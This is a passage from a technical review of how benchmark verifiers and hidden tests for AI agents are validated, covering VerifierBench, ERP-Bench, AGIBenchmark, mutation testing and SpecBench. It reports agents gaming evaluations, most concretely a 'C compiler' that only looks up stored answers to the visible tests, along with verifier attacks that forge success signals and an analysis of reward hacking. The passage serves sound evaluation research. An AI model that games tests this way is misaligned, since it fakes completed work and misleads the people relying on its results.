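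The result also depends on how subtle the near misses are. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers dropped one line from each accepted fix, and the tests caught every altered patch on the 138 tasks that passed the gates. But on 42% of the benchmark's tasks, PROBE's tests separated the accepted fix from a variant that had passed the existing tests. A fix with a missing line probably breaks something obvious, whereas PROBE used a model to write variants intended to pass.

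The team also found faults in other official verifiers. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one. One checks a data-processing task by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". In DeepSWE, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference fix with one block of edits removed. Most of the faults in the audit made verifiers too lenient.

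The researchers describe passing the gates as necessary for a trustworthy verdict but not sufficient, since the gates cover only the attempts they built.

### VerifierBench and its checks

Generated verifiers tend to have the opposite fault. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how often they accept valid attempts and reject invalid ones. An agent receives the instructions and environment that it would need to do a task, but it writes a verifier for the task instead. The researchers then run the verifier on hidden attempts. There are 4,993 of these, spread over 222 tasks from six benchmarks, in four groups:

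| Group | Correct verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | pass | 222 |
| Valid variants | pass | 1,344 |
| Ordinary errors | fail | 2,629 |
| Attacks | fail | 798 |

Of the valid variants, 840 differ from the reference only in formatting or other irrelevant details, and 504 use a different method. The ordinary errors include unfinished attempts, near misses and attempts that complete the task but break something else. The attacks exploit gaps in a verifier's checks, forge signs of success or interfere with the verification.

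Before using a task, Yin and colleagues put its original verifier and its attempts through six checks:

- **Replay:** The verifier's verdicts match the labels that the researchers assigned when they built the attempts.
- **Repeatability:** Running an attempt again gives the same verdict.
- **Provenance:** Every recorded verdict can be traced to exact versions of the attempt and the verifier.
- **Consistent labels:** No two attempts that look identical to the verifier have opposite labels.
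- **Trivial verifiers:** The attempts expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference.
- **Mutation testing:** If someone alters one of the verifier's checks, at least one verdict changes.

These checks overlap heavily with Veritas's gates, but three people worked on both papers, so the similarity is not independent support for the approach. The check on trivial verifiers covers a verifier that accepts only the reference, which three-state calibration would miss. As in *GameLogicBench*, exposing such a verifier takes a second correct attempt.

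The six checks led the researchers to exclude 45 of the 267 tasks they started with. In 35 of them, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Test suites often skip a test when something it needs is missing, so this fault can reward an attempt for leaving work undone. The other ten had various faults:

| Source | Tasks | Fault |
|---|---|---|
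| BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls | 5 | answer key conflicts with the rules on default values |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | misread test output, and full credit for an empty report |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | counts a browser that fails to start as a passed check |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | gives different verdicts on the same attempt |

The SWE-bench fault allowed a no-op run to pass. When the report contained no tests, there were no failures, so the grading code awarded full credit.

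### Why rejecting everything looks good

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models with the same agent software. The models' verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid attempts and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. To combine the two rates, the researchers use

score = % of valid attempts accepted + % of invalid attempts rejected − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100. A verifier that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, as does one that accepts everything.

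| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |
| *Rejects everything* | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Testing these verifiers only on bad attempts would rank Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro above GPT-6 Astra, although Doubao rejects nearly three-quarters of valid work. The best result in the study, 66.2, came from Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

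The share of valid attempts that the 19 models' verifiers accepted varied widely by task type. It averaged 79.2% when the verifier only had to check a set of tool calls, 40.2% for code changes, and 27.7% for tasks like those in τ²-bench, where the verifier judges an interaction or its final state.

Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task. In records for nine of the models, these verifiers accounted for between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of its 222 verifiers rejected everything.

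The published figures for those runs make it possible to estimate how well the other verifiers did. A verifier that rejects everything contributes 0% to the average for valid attempts and 100% to the average for invalid ones. In one of the four sets of runs, GPT-6 Astra accepted 64.0% of valid attempts and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, and 75 verifiers rejected everything. For the remaining 147, this gives

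```
valid accepted   = 64.0 × 222 / 147               = about 97%
invalid rejected = (95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) / 147  = about 92%
```

The other three sets give 97% to 98% and 89% to 90%. So about a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers were useless and the rest were, if anything, a little too lenient, rather than all of them being slightly too strict. Running each verifier on one correct attempt would have exposed all the useless ones.

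### Self-tests that share the verifier's mistake

The agents could have made that check themselves, since they could write sample attempts and run their draft verifiers on them. Yin and colleagues investigated why this didn't help by examining 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, from 12 tasks, whose false rejections they could trace to a rule that the task doesn't impose.

In eight cases, the agent's sample attempts happened to obey the unjustified rule. One task was to repair Django, and the agent's verifier rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. This is an ordinary name for a source file, and all four valid attempts edited one. The agent's own correct sample passed because it edited `query.py` instead.

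More samples of this kind would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent had assumed that a correct repair would be elsewhere. Wrong patches wouldn't have helped either, because they should fail anyway, and their failure doesn't show whether the verifier rejected them for a good reason. To find the fault, the agent would have had to check each of its rules against the task, then test the verifier on a correct attempt that broke any rule the task didn't state.

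In the other eight cases, no correct sample ever passed, and the agent submitted the verifier anyway. For one banking task, the agent listed the tools that a run could use but left out one that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid attempts used this tool, and the verifier rejected them all. The agent's correct sample didn't use the tool but failed for another reason. The agent had used up its 20 permitted runs in the task environment and couldn't replay the sample. In its final message, it acknowledged that it had not confirmed a pass.

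With more reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra exceeded this limit on 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4 in one agent program, and on 98 instead of 21 in another. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the high-effort agent in the first program reached the limit before it had written a verifier to test. Extra effort changed the overall score by about one point or less.

Yin and colleagues chose these 16 verifiers because they had failed, so the even split between the two causes is weak evidence of how common each one is. The first cause can also affect people who write both a test and its calibration programs, as Veit did. TestPrism's Joint Success Function, which gives credit only if every verdict is right, would detect such errors because other agents wrote the valid programs.

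### Controls in Anchor and AGIBenchmark

In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) try to prevent disagreements between a task and its verifier by generating both from one source. An expert describes a business process, such as buying stock to fill customers' orders, and an engineer turns the description into constraints and a goal, such as minimum spending. A solver finds the best possible result. Software then generates the instructions, the starting database, the reference solution and the verifier.

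ERP-Bench, which was built with this method, has 300 tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage sales, stock and manufacturing. On every task, the reference solution received full marks and a run that took no action scored zero.

These results are reassuring but limited. The reference and the verifier come from the same constraints, so they should agree unless the software that generates them has a bug. A no-op run fails if the verifier detects even one unmet requirement, and the hard tasks average 123 checks each. Rana and Ivanov don't mention near misses when they describe how they validated the verifiers, so these two controls leave most of the individual checks untested.

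Anchor also flags any run that satisfies every constraint and still beats the solver's best result. None of 16,159 agent runs did. This check can catch a verifier that is more lenient than the solver, but not a business rule missing from the shared constraints. The solver's result would not account for such a rule either, so an agent that broke it could at most equal that result. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that a verifier can match its instructions perfectly while both misrepresent the business.

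ERP-Bench does handle other correct routes well. If two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent can use either, because the verifier accepts any final state that meets the constraints and matches the best result. τ-bench would reject one of the two, because it compares the final database with a single correct one.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, put more work into wrong attempts. Their benchmark has 24 tasks, including booking travel, matching invoices and repairing code. Its verifiers give up to three separate verdicts: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it followed the rules on the way, and whether the evidence supports its result. In a code repair, for example, they can come apart like this:

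| Attempt | Goal | Process | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair, tested before submission | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct repair, never tested | pass | pass | fail |
| Correct repair, but the agent tried to edit a protected file | pass | fail | pass |

Zhu and colleagues wrote 147 wrong solutions, between four and ten per task, and required each to fail exactly the verdict it was meant to fail. This serves the same purpose as G3. An attempt that fails only on evidence shows that the evidence check works. A no-op run could fail all three verdicts, so it would still fail if one of them were broken. The requirement may be looser in practice, because the paper also says that one kind of wrong solution, repeating an operation without checking, breaks the process rules and sometimes the goal as well.

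That wrong solution belongs to a pair. In half of the tasks, a step such as issuing a refund first returns an unclear reply like "pending". The researchers prepared two versions of each task, one in which the refund went through and one in which it didn't:

| Agent's response to the unclear reply | Refund went through | Refund didn't go through |
|---|---|---|
| Issues the refund again | fail: two refunds | pass |
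| Finishes without checking | pass | fail: no refund |
| Checks, then decides | pass | pass |

With only one version of the task, an agent could pass without checking. These near misses also resemble what real agents do. Zhu and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models, which completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had gone through but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In 235 of the 310 runs that received an unclear reply, the agent managed neither to check the result nor to repeat the operation.

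Before these results were collected, four reviewers looked for ways to pass without doing the task and wrote other legitimate solutions to see whether the verifiers would reject them. Afterwards, an AI coding assistant that had helped build the original verifiers wrote a second set from the task descriptions. In all 1,080 runs, the two sets agreed on whether the agent reached the goal, but they disagreed on 12 verdicts about process or evidence, and the second set was wrong in nine of those.

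In the other three, the original verifier had been too lenient, despite the 147 wrong solutions. In one of these runs, a purchasing report described a cheaper quote as more expensive.

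## What rejecting a bad implementation establishes

AGIBenchmark's verifiers rejected 147 wrong solutions that its builders wrote to test them, but later passed three agent runs that should have failed. This can happen because rejecting a bad implementation shows only that the test rejects that one, and others that break the contract may still pass. Accepting even one program that breaks the contract, however, shows that the test is inadequate, no matter how many other programs it judges correctly.

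### Strength and the number of rejections

A test's strength is the share of plausible wrong implementations that it rejects. This share is meaningful only if the tester specifies which programs count as plausible. They could be programs that current agents write for the task that pass the visible tests but break the contract, or they could be a set of mutants. The choice can change the result a great deal. GameLogicBench's end-state verifier caught a much larger share of the agents' failed submissions than of the mutants. For numerical code, the set should also include errors of different sizes, because a test that catches a large error can miss a small one.

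Suppose a test has strength *s*, and a tester draws *n* wrong programs from the population at random and independently. The chance that the test rejects all of them is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times. If it does reject them all, the 95% lower bound on its strength is the value of *s* that makes this chance 5%:

```
s^n = 0.05
s   = 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Programs drawn, all rejected | 95% lower bound on strength |
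|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

After one rejection, the test could still miss 95% of the wrong programs in the population.

Pooling several tasks gives information only about the average strength of their tests. If Veit's seventeen bad implementations were random draws, one for each task, their seventeen rejections would put the average strength of his hidden tests at 84% or more, but the tests for any single task could still have a strength of 5%.

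### When one author writes both programs

Veit wrote the bad implementations by hand, so they were not random draws. If an author thinks of a mistake, writes a check for it and then writes a program that makes it, the program will fail even if the test is otherwise weak. The 5% bound doesn't hold in this case, because it assumes that a weak test has a good chance of accepting the program.

Suppose that, of every hundred wrong solutions agents write for the sorting task, 99 drop repeated numbers and one reorders the caller's list. The hidden test from the worked example uses a list without repeats, so it rejects only the solution that reorders the list, which gives the test a strength of 1%. The test still rejects its author's bad implementation every time, because that implementation sorts in place.

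Revising a test causes the same problem. If the bad implementation passes and the author strengthens the test until it rejects that implementation, the final rejection was certain. The 127 mutants that escaped GameLogicBench's original verifiers revealed gaps, but a repaired verifier's success on the same mutants is little evidence of its strength. Measuring that strength would require new programs drawn after the repair.

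An author can get closer to a random draw by finishing the test first and then collecting failed attempts from agents, as TestPrism did with other people's tasks. The bound then applies to those agents. All eight AUTHZ runs by Sonnet and Opus left out the same rule, which is evidence about what those two models write but not about the mistakes another model might make.

### Which of the AUTHZ checks work?

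Veit's bad implementation for AUTHZ fails all three hidden checks. If someone disabled any two of them, the bad implementation would still fail overall and the good one would still pass. The bad implementation fails under seven of the eight possible combinations of enabled and disabled checks, so it can reveal a problem only when all three are disabled.

To validate each check, a tester needs a version of the good implementation with a single fault that only that check should catch:

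| Version | Resource level | Field level | Error opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good implementation | pass | pass | pass |
| Answers "Forbidden" when a user reads another tenant's project | fail | pass | pass |
| Lets every user edit any field and delete projects | pass | fail | pass |
| Answers "Forbidden" when a user updates or deletes another tenant's project | pass | pass | fail |
| Veit's bad implementation | fail | fail | fail |

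If the error-opacity check didn't work, the version with the faulty update and delete functions would pass every check, but the bad implementation would still fail overall.

All eight of the models' runs failed only the field-level check, so they already provide a program for that check. The other two versions need only a change of wording in the good implementation, as long as its functions don't share the code that looks up a project.

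The same argument applies inside the field-level check, which has four conditions: a developer can't change the billing code, a project manager can't change it, an administrator can, and a developer can't delete a project. A version with no restrictions breaks three of these at once, so the check would reject it even if only one of the three were tested correctly. Validating the three separately requires one version that wrongly lets developers but not project managers edit billing codes, one that does the reverse, and one that lets developers delete projects. A version that stops administrators from editing billing codes tests the remaining condition.

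### Rejection for an irrelevant reason

A program can also fail a hidden test for a reason unrelated to the fault its author deliberately introduced. It may crash, or return the right answer in the wrong format. A check that looked for the exact text "Not found" would reject a program that answered "Project not found", although that answer leaks no information.

Veit's method partly protects against this because the bad implementation must pass the visible tests, and a program that doesn't run at all fails them. The visible tests would still miss a crash that occurs only on the hidden test's inputs, so the tester has to read the failure message.

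A crash can even make a check pass. In Node.js, the following line passes if the edit raises any error:

```javascript
assert.throws(() =>
  updateProject(developer, id, { billingCode: "X" }));
```

If the field-level check contained only this line, a typing error that broke `updateProject` would look like protection for the billing code. The check guards against this by also requiring the administrator's edit to succeed.

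Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, show how much work it can take to rule out irrelevant failures. They wanted tests that failed because of real bugs in five Java programs. They began with 1,179 pairs of versions from before and after a fix, of which 836 compiled. They then inspected each test that failed before the fix and passed after it, and found that some had failed because they depended on other tests or gave inconsistent results between runs. Only 437 pairs had a test that exposed the bug, and the researchers could separate the fix from unrelated changes for 357 of those.

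Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, keep separate counts of programs that don't run and programs that a test rejects. On one set of tasks, the tool mutmut produced 2,841 mutants, of which 1,063 didn't compile or ran out of time. The visible tests rejected 83% of the rest. Counting the broken programs as rejections would have raised the figure to 89%.

### The theory of mutation testing

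Mutation testing is the general theory of trying tests on deliberately faulty programs. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave an early statement of it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). They observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out the reasoning behind the method. It rests on the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. Let *P* be the program and *D* the test inputs. The tester establishes two conditions:

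- *P* gives the right answer on every input in *D*.
- Every program close to *P* either behaves exactly like *P* or gives a different answer on some input in *D*.

Suppose *P* is wrong. By the hypothesis, some correct program *Q* is close to it. *Q* doesn't behave exactly like *P*, so the two give different answers on some input in *D*. But both programs give the right answer on every input in *D*, which is a contradiction. So *P* must be correct.

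There are usually too many close programs to try them all, so testers try only mutants with one small change each and rely on the coupling effect for the rest.

In three-state calibration, the tester already trusts the good implementation and wants to know whether the test rejects wrong programs similar to it. This is the second condition. Running the test on a single bad implementation checks this condition for one such program.

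Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for some very simple kinds of program. One is a decision table, a set of rules that link combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. Each mutant changes one "don't care" entry to "yes" or "no". Tests that catch all these mutants also catch every other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has about a million possible inputs, but catching all its mutants takes at most 400 tests.

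The proof requires every rule to trigger a different set of actions. The researchers also give two tables that break this requirement and produce different results for at least one input. A set of eight tests catches every mutant of the first table but does not distinguish that table from the second. The coupling effect is not a theorem for ordinary programs, so it has to be measured.

### Mutants that no test can catch

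Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. In the sorting function, replacing `list(items)` with `items[:]` changes the code but still copies the list. No test can catch such an "equivalent mutant", and no general procedure can identify all of them.

Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found lower rates of 2.0% for Major, a rule-based tool, and 3.1% for the model GPT-4o.

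Equivalent mutants make a test look weaker than it is. A test that catches 80 of 100 mutants has caught 80% of the faulty ones if the other 20 are all faulty, but 100% if the other 20 are all equivalent. Mutants that behave differently but still meet the contract, like SWE-Mutation's reworded error messages, also lower the test's score when it rightly accepts them.

### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

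Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on their 357 real bugs and about 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they compared test suites that differed only by one test that exposed the bug. If that test also caught mutants that the rest of the suite missed, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants.

Mutants made with the existing mutation rules were coupled to 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants. A suite can therefore do very well on mutants and still lack the test that would catch a real bug. Still, suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real bugs, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code each suite ran.

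Language models write more realistic mutants than fixed rules do. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the two on 851 real Java bugs. They counted a bug as detected if the tests that revealed it also caught a mutant. Model-written mutants detected 76% of the bugs and rule-based ones 44%. However, more of the model-written mutants failed to compile, duplicated other programs or were equivalent to the original.

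In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) raised the figure to 92.6% on 1,991 bugs. Their system shows the model similar bugs from other projects and trains it on mutants that behave like real bugs. One of its mutants counts the columns of a dataset where the original counts the rows, a mistake a person could easily make.

The 92.6% describes how well mutants stand in for bugs, not what share of bugs a test catches, so it isn't a measure of test strength. It is also not an improvement on Just and colleagues' 73%, because their definition of coupling is stricter.

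Andrews (2005) reports that hand-written faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, while generated mutants were similar to real ones. If that holds generally, rejecting a hand-written bad implementation is better evidence than rejecting a typical agent's mistake. AUTHZ is a counterexample, because the hand-written program failed three checks and the models' programs failed only one.

### Mutants written to pass the visible tests

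Kiele and colleagues' mutants are the closest match to Veit's bad implementation. They gave a model a small Python task, its correct solution and its visible tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They then ran the result on a much larger hidden suite. For comparison, they also asked the model for bugs without showing it the tests. These are the results on 164 tasks:

| Source of the mutants | Passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones |
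|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the visible tests | 144 of 164 (88%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without them | 20 of 164 (12%) |
| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4%) |

The experiment also gives a rare estimate of the strength of hidden tests, because different people wrote the tests and the model never saw them. With a second set of 378 tasks included, the hidden tests rejected 443 of the mutants that had passed the visible ones and accepted 65. One of the researchers examined the 65 by hand. He or she judged that 49 were real bugs that the hidden tests had missed, 9 were equivalent to the original and 7 depended on an ambiguity in the task. Leaving out the last two groups gives

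```
strength = 443 / (443 + 49) = about 90%
```

This is an average over all the tasks, for bugs that one model wrote to get past the visible tests. It also depends on one person's judgments, some of which are debatable. For example, one of the 49 bugs appears only when a program counts how often an empty string occurs in another string, and the task may not cover that case.

For the tasks where the hidden tests missed a bug, one bad implementation was enough to prove that the tests had a gap. For each of the other tasks, the only evidence that the tests catch bugs is still that they rejected one bad implementation.

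### Do agents write programs like this?

A bad implementation is useful only if real attempts fail in a similar way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that pass visible tests but fail hidden ones. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires.

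The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones were often much worse. Here are four of the programs:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

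The first compiler doesn't compile anything. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The software directing the agent kept this version over the genuine one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but not with the others. In the SQL database, a query that joined two tables and grouped the result failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns from the join.

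The worst gap grew with task size, from 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference under 10,000 lines to 100 points on those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap sizes are probably out of date.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the user wants. This is too broad, because combining features is harder than building them separately, and an imperfect program written in good faith would also show a gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling such different mechanisms into one rate.

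An experiment suggests that the causes differ. When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently do the work once the tests required it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

For calibration, the kind of program matters more than the cause. The SQL database is a good model for a bad implementation because it is a serious attempt with parts that don't fit together. The lookup table is a poor model because it isn't close to any correct compiler. The competent programmer hypothesis therefore doesn't apply to it, and almost any new input makes it fail.

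A well-chosen bad implementation can reveal what an evaluation fails to test. Claude's C Compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs its developers ran from an established suite, but it failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests, mostly because it accepted invalid code, such as a call with too many arguments. The established suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. Testing the suite with one compiler known to accept invalid code would have revealed this gap, because the compiler would have passed.

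### Wang and Huang's argument

Veit cites a theoretical reason to expect programs that neglect hidden requirements. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of their job that nobody measures. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several requirements, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent gives each requirement a weight:

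```
measured:    λr + (1 − λ)w
unmeasured:  (1 − λ)w
```

Here *w* is how much the designer values the requirement, *r* is the reward for meeting it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent follows the reward instead of the designer's aims. Unmeasured requirements earn no reward, so the agent gives them less weight relative to the others and spends less effort on them than the designer would want.

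For example, suppose the sorting task's visible test measures the order of the list and nothing measures whether the original changes. Let *w* and *r* be 1 and λ be 0.5, and let the quality of each part be the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then gives the order a weight of 1 and protecting the original a weight of 0.5. It maximizes its weighted total by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so it spends 80% on the order and 20% on protecting the original. The designer would prefer 50% on each.

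The conclusion follows from the model, but its assumptions don't always fit programming:

- **The agent partly follows the reward.** If λ is 0, the neglect disappears. If it is 0.1, the unmeasured requirement gets 45% of the effort instead of 50%. The model predicts the direction of the effect, and only measurement can establish its size.
- **The evaluation leaves something out.** This is realistic for an operating system but not for every small function. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification can be an exception.
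- **Each requirement needs its own effort.** In Python, `sorted(items)` returns the right order and protects the original in one call. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such overlaps reduce the neglect, though they argue that some will remain unless every unmeasured requirement overlaps completely with measured ones.
- **More effort always improves the measured part.** A pass-or-fail test offers nothing more once the program passes. An agent in the model would then spend its remaining effort on the unmeasured requirements.

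The last assumption matters for SpecBench. Its agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still had large gaps, so shifting effort toward those tests can't be the whole explanation. The agents may have stopped when the tests passed, or they may have been unable to do the rest.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows "without bound" as agents gain more tools, because evaluators can measure a smaller and smaller share of what matters. Veit repeats this claim. The proof assumes that neglect increases as that share falls, which the earlier result doesn't establish. Extending the example above to many requirements, with the same weights, gives the opposite pattern:

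| Share of requirements measured | Effort on each unmeasured one, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 97% |

When the evaluation measures only one requirement in a hundred, that requirement draws little effort away from the other 99. The claim can still hold if the reward for each measured requirement rises as fewer are measured, but the proof doesn't include that condition.

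In the model, "hacking" means only falling short of the best possible division of effort, which is less than the word may suggest. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which pursuing the measured reward leads to poor results on the true one. The paper shows that an imperfect reward can avoid this if the agent chooses from a finite set of strategies.

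The argument therefore gives some reason to test for neglected requirements, but it doesn't show which ones agents will neglect. Hidden tests are also finite, and they leave out some requirements too.

### The good implementation

The asymmetry also applies to correct programs. A test is faulty if it fails a program that meets the contract, but a test that passes one may still reject other correct programs.

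The same formula gives a lower bound on the share of valid alternatives that the test accepts, so one acceptance gives a bound of 5% at best. The reference is especially unlike a random draw, because test authors often base their tests on it. In TestPrism's larger experiment, about a quarter of the suites that rejected the baseline and accepted the reference also rejected another correct program.

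A tester would need 59 random valid programs, all accepted, to show with 95% confidence that a test accepts at least 95% of valid programs. Showing that it rejects wrong programs at the same rate, with the same confidence, would take another 59 random wrong programs, all rejected.

### The case for a single bad implementation

Few authors will collect 118 programs for every task, but writing one bad implementation takes little work. If it passes the visible tests and reliably fails the hidden test, it proves that the hidden test checks something the visible tests don't, because otherwise every program that passed the visible tests would pass the hidden one too. This holds even if the program wasn't chosen at random and the same author wrote both the program and the test.

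Writing the plausible wrong implementation also checks the contract, because the author has to find a specific way for a program to look right but be wrong. If no such way exists, the contract may require nothing beyond the visible tests, or it may contain an option that no program can violate, as some of Veit's contracts for kernels do.

Wrong implementations now take less effort to produce, so there is less reason to stop at one. In Kiele and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took about 37 seconds for each mutant that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. At that rate, 59 would take about 36 minutes, although these were small functions and a person would still have to examine any mutants that passed both sets of tests. Mutants from one model and one prompt aren't a random sample of agents' mistakes, so the 95% bound wouldn't apply, but they could supply a separate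 faulty version for each hidden check.
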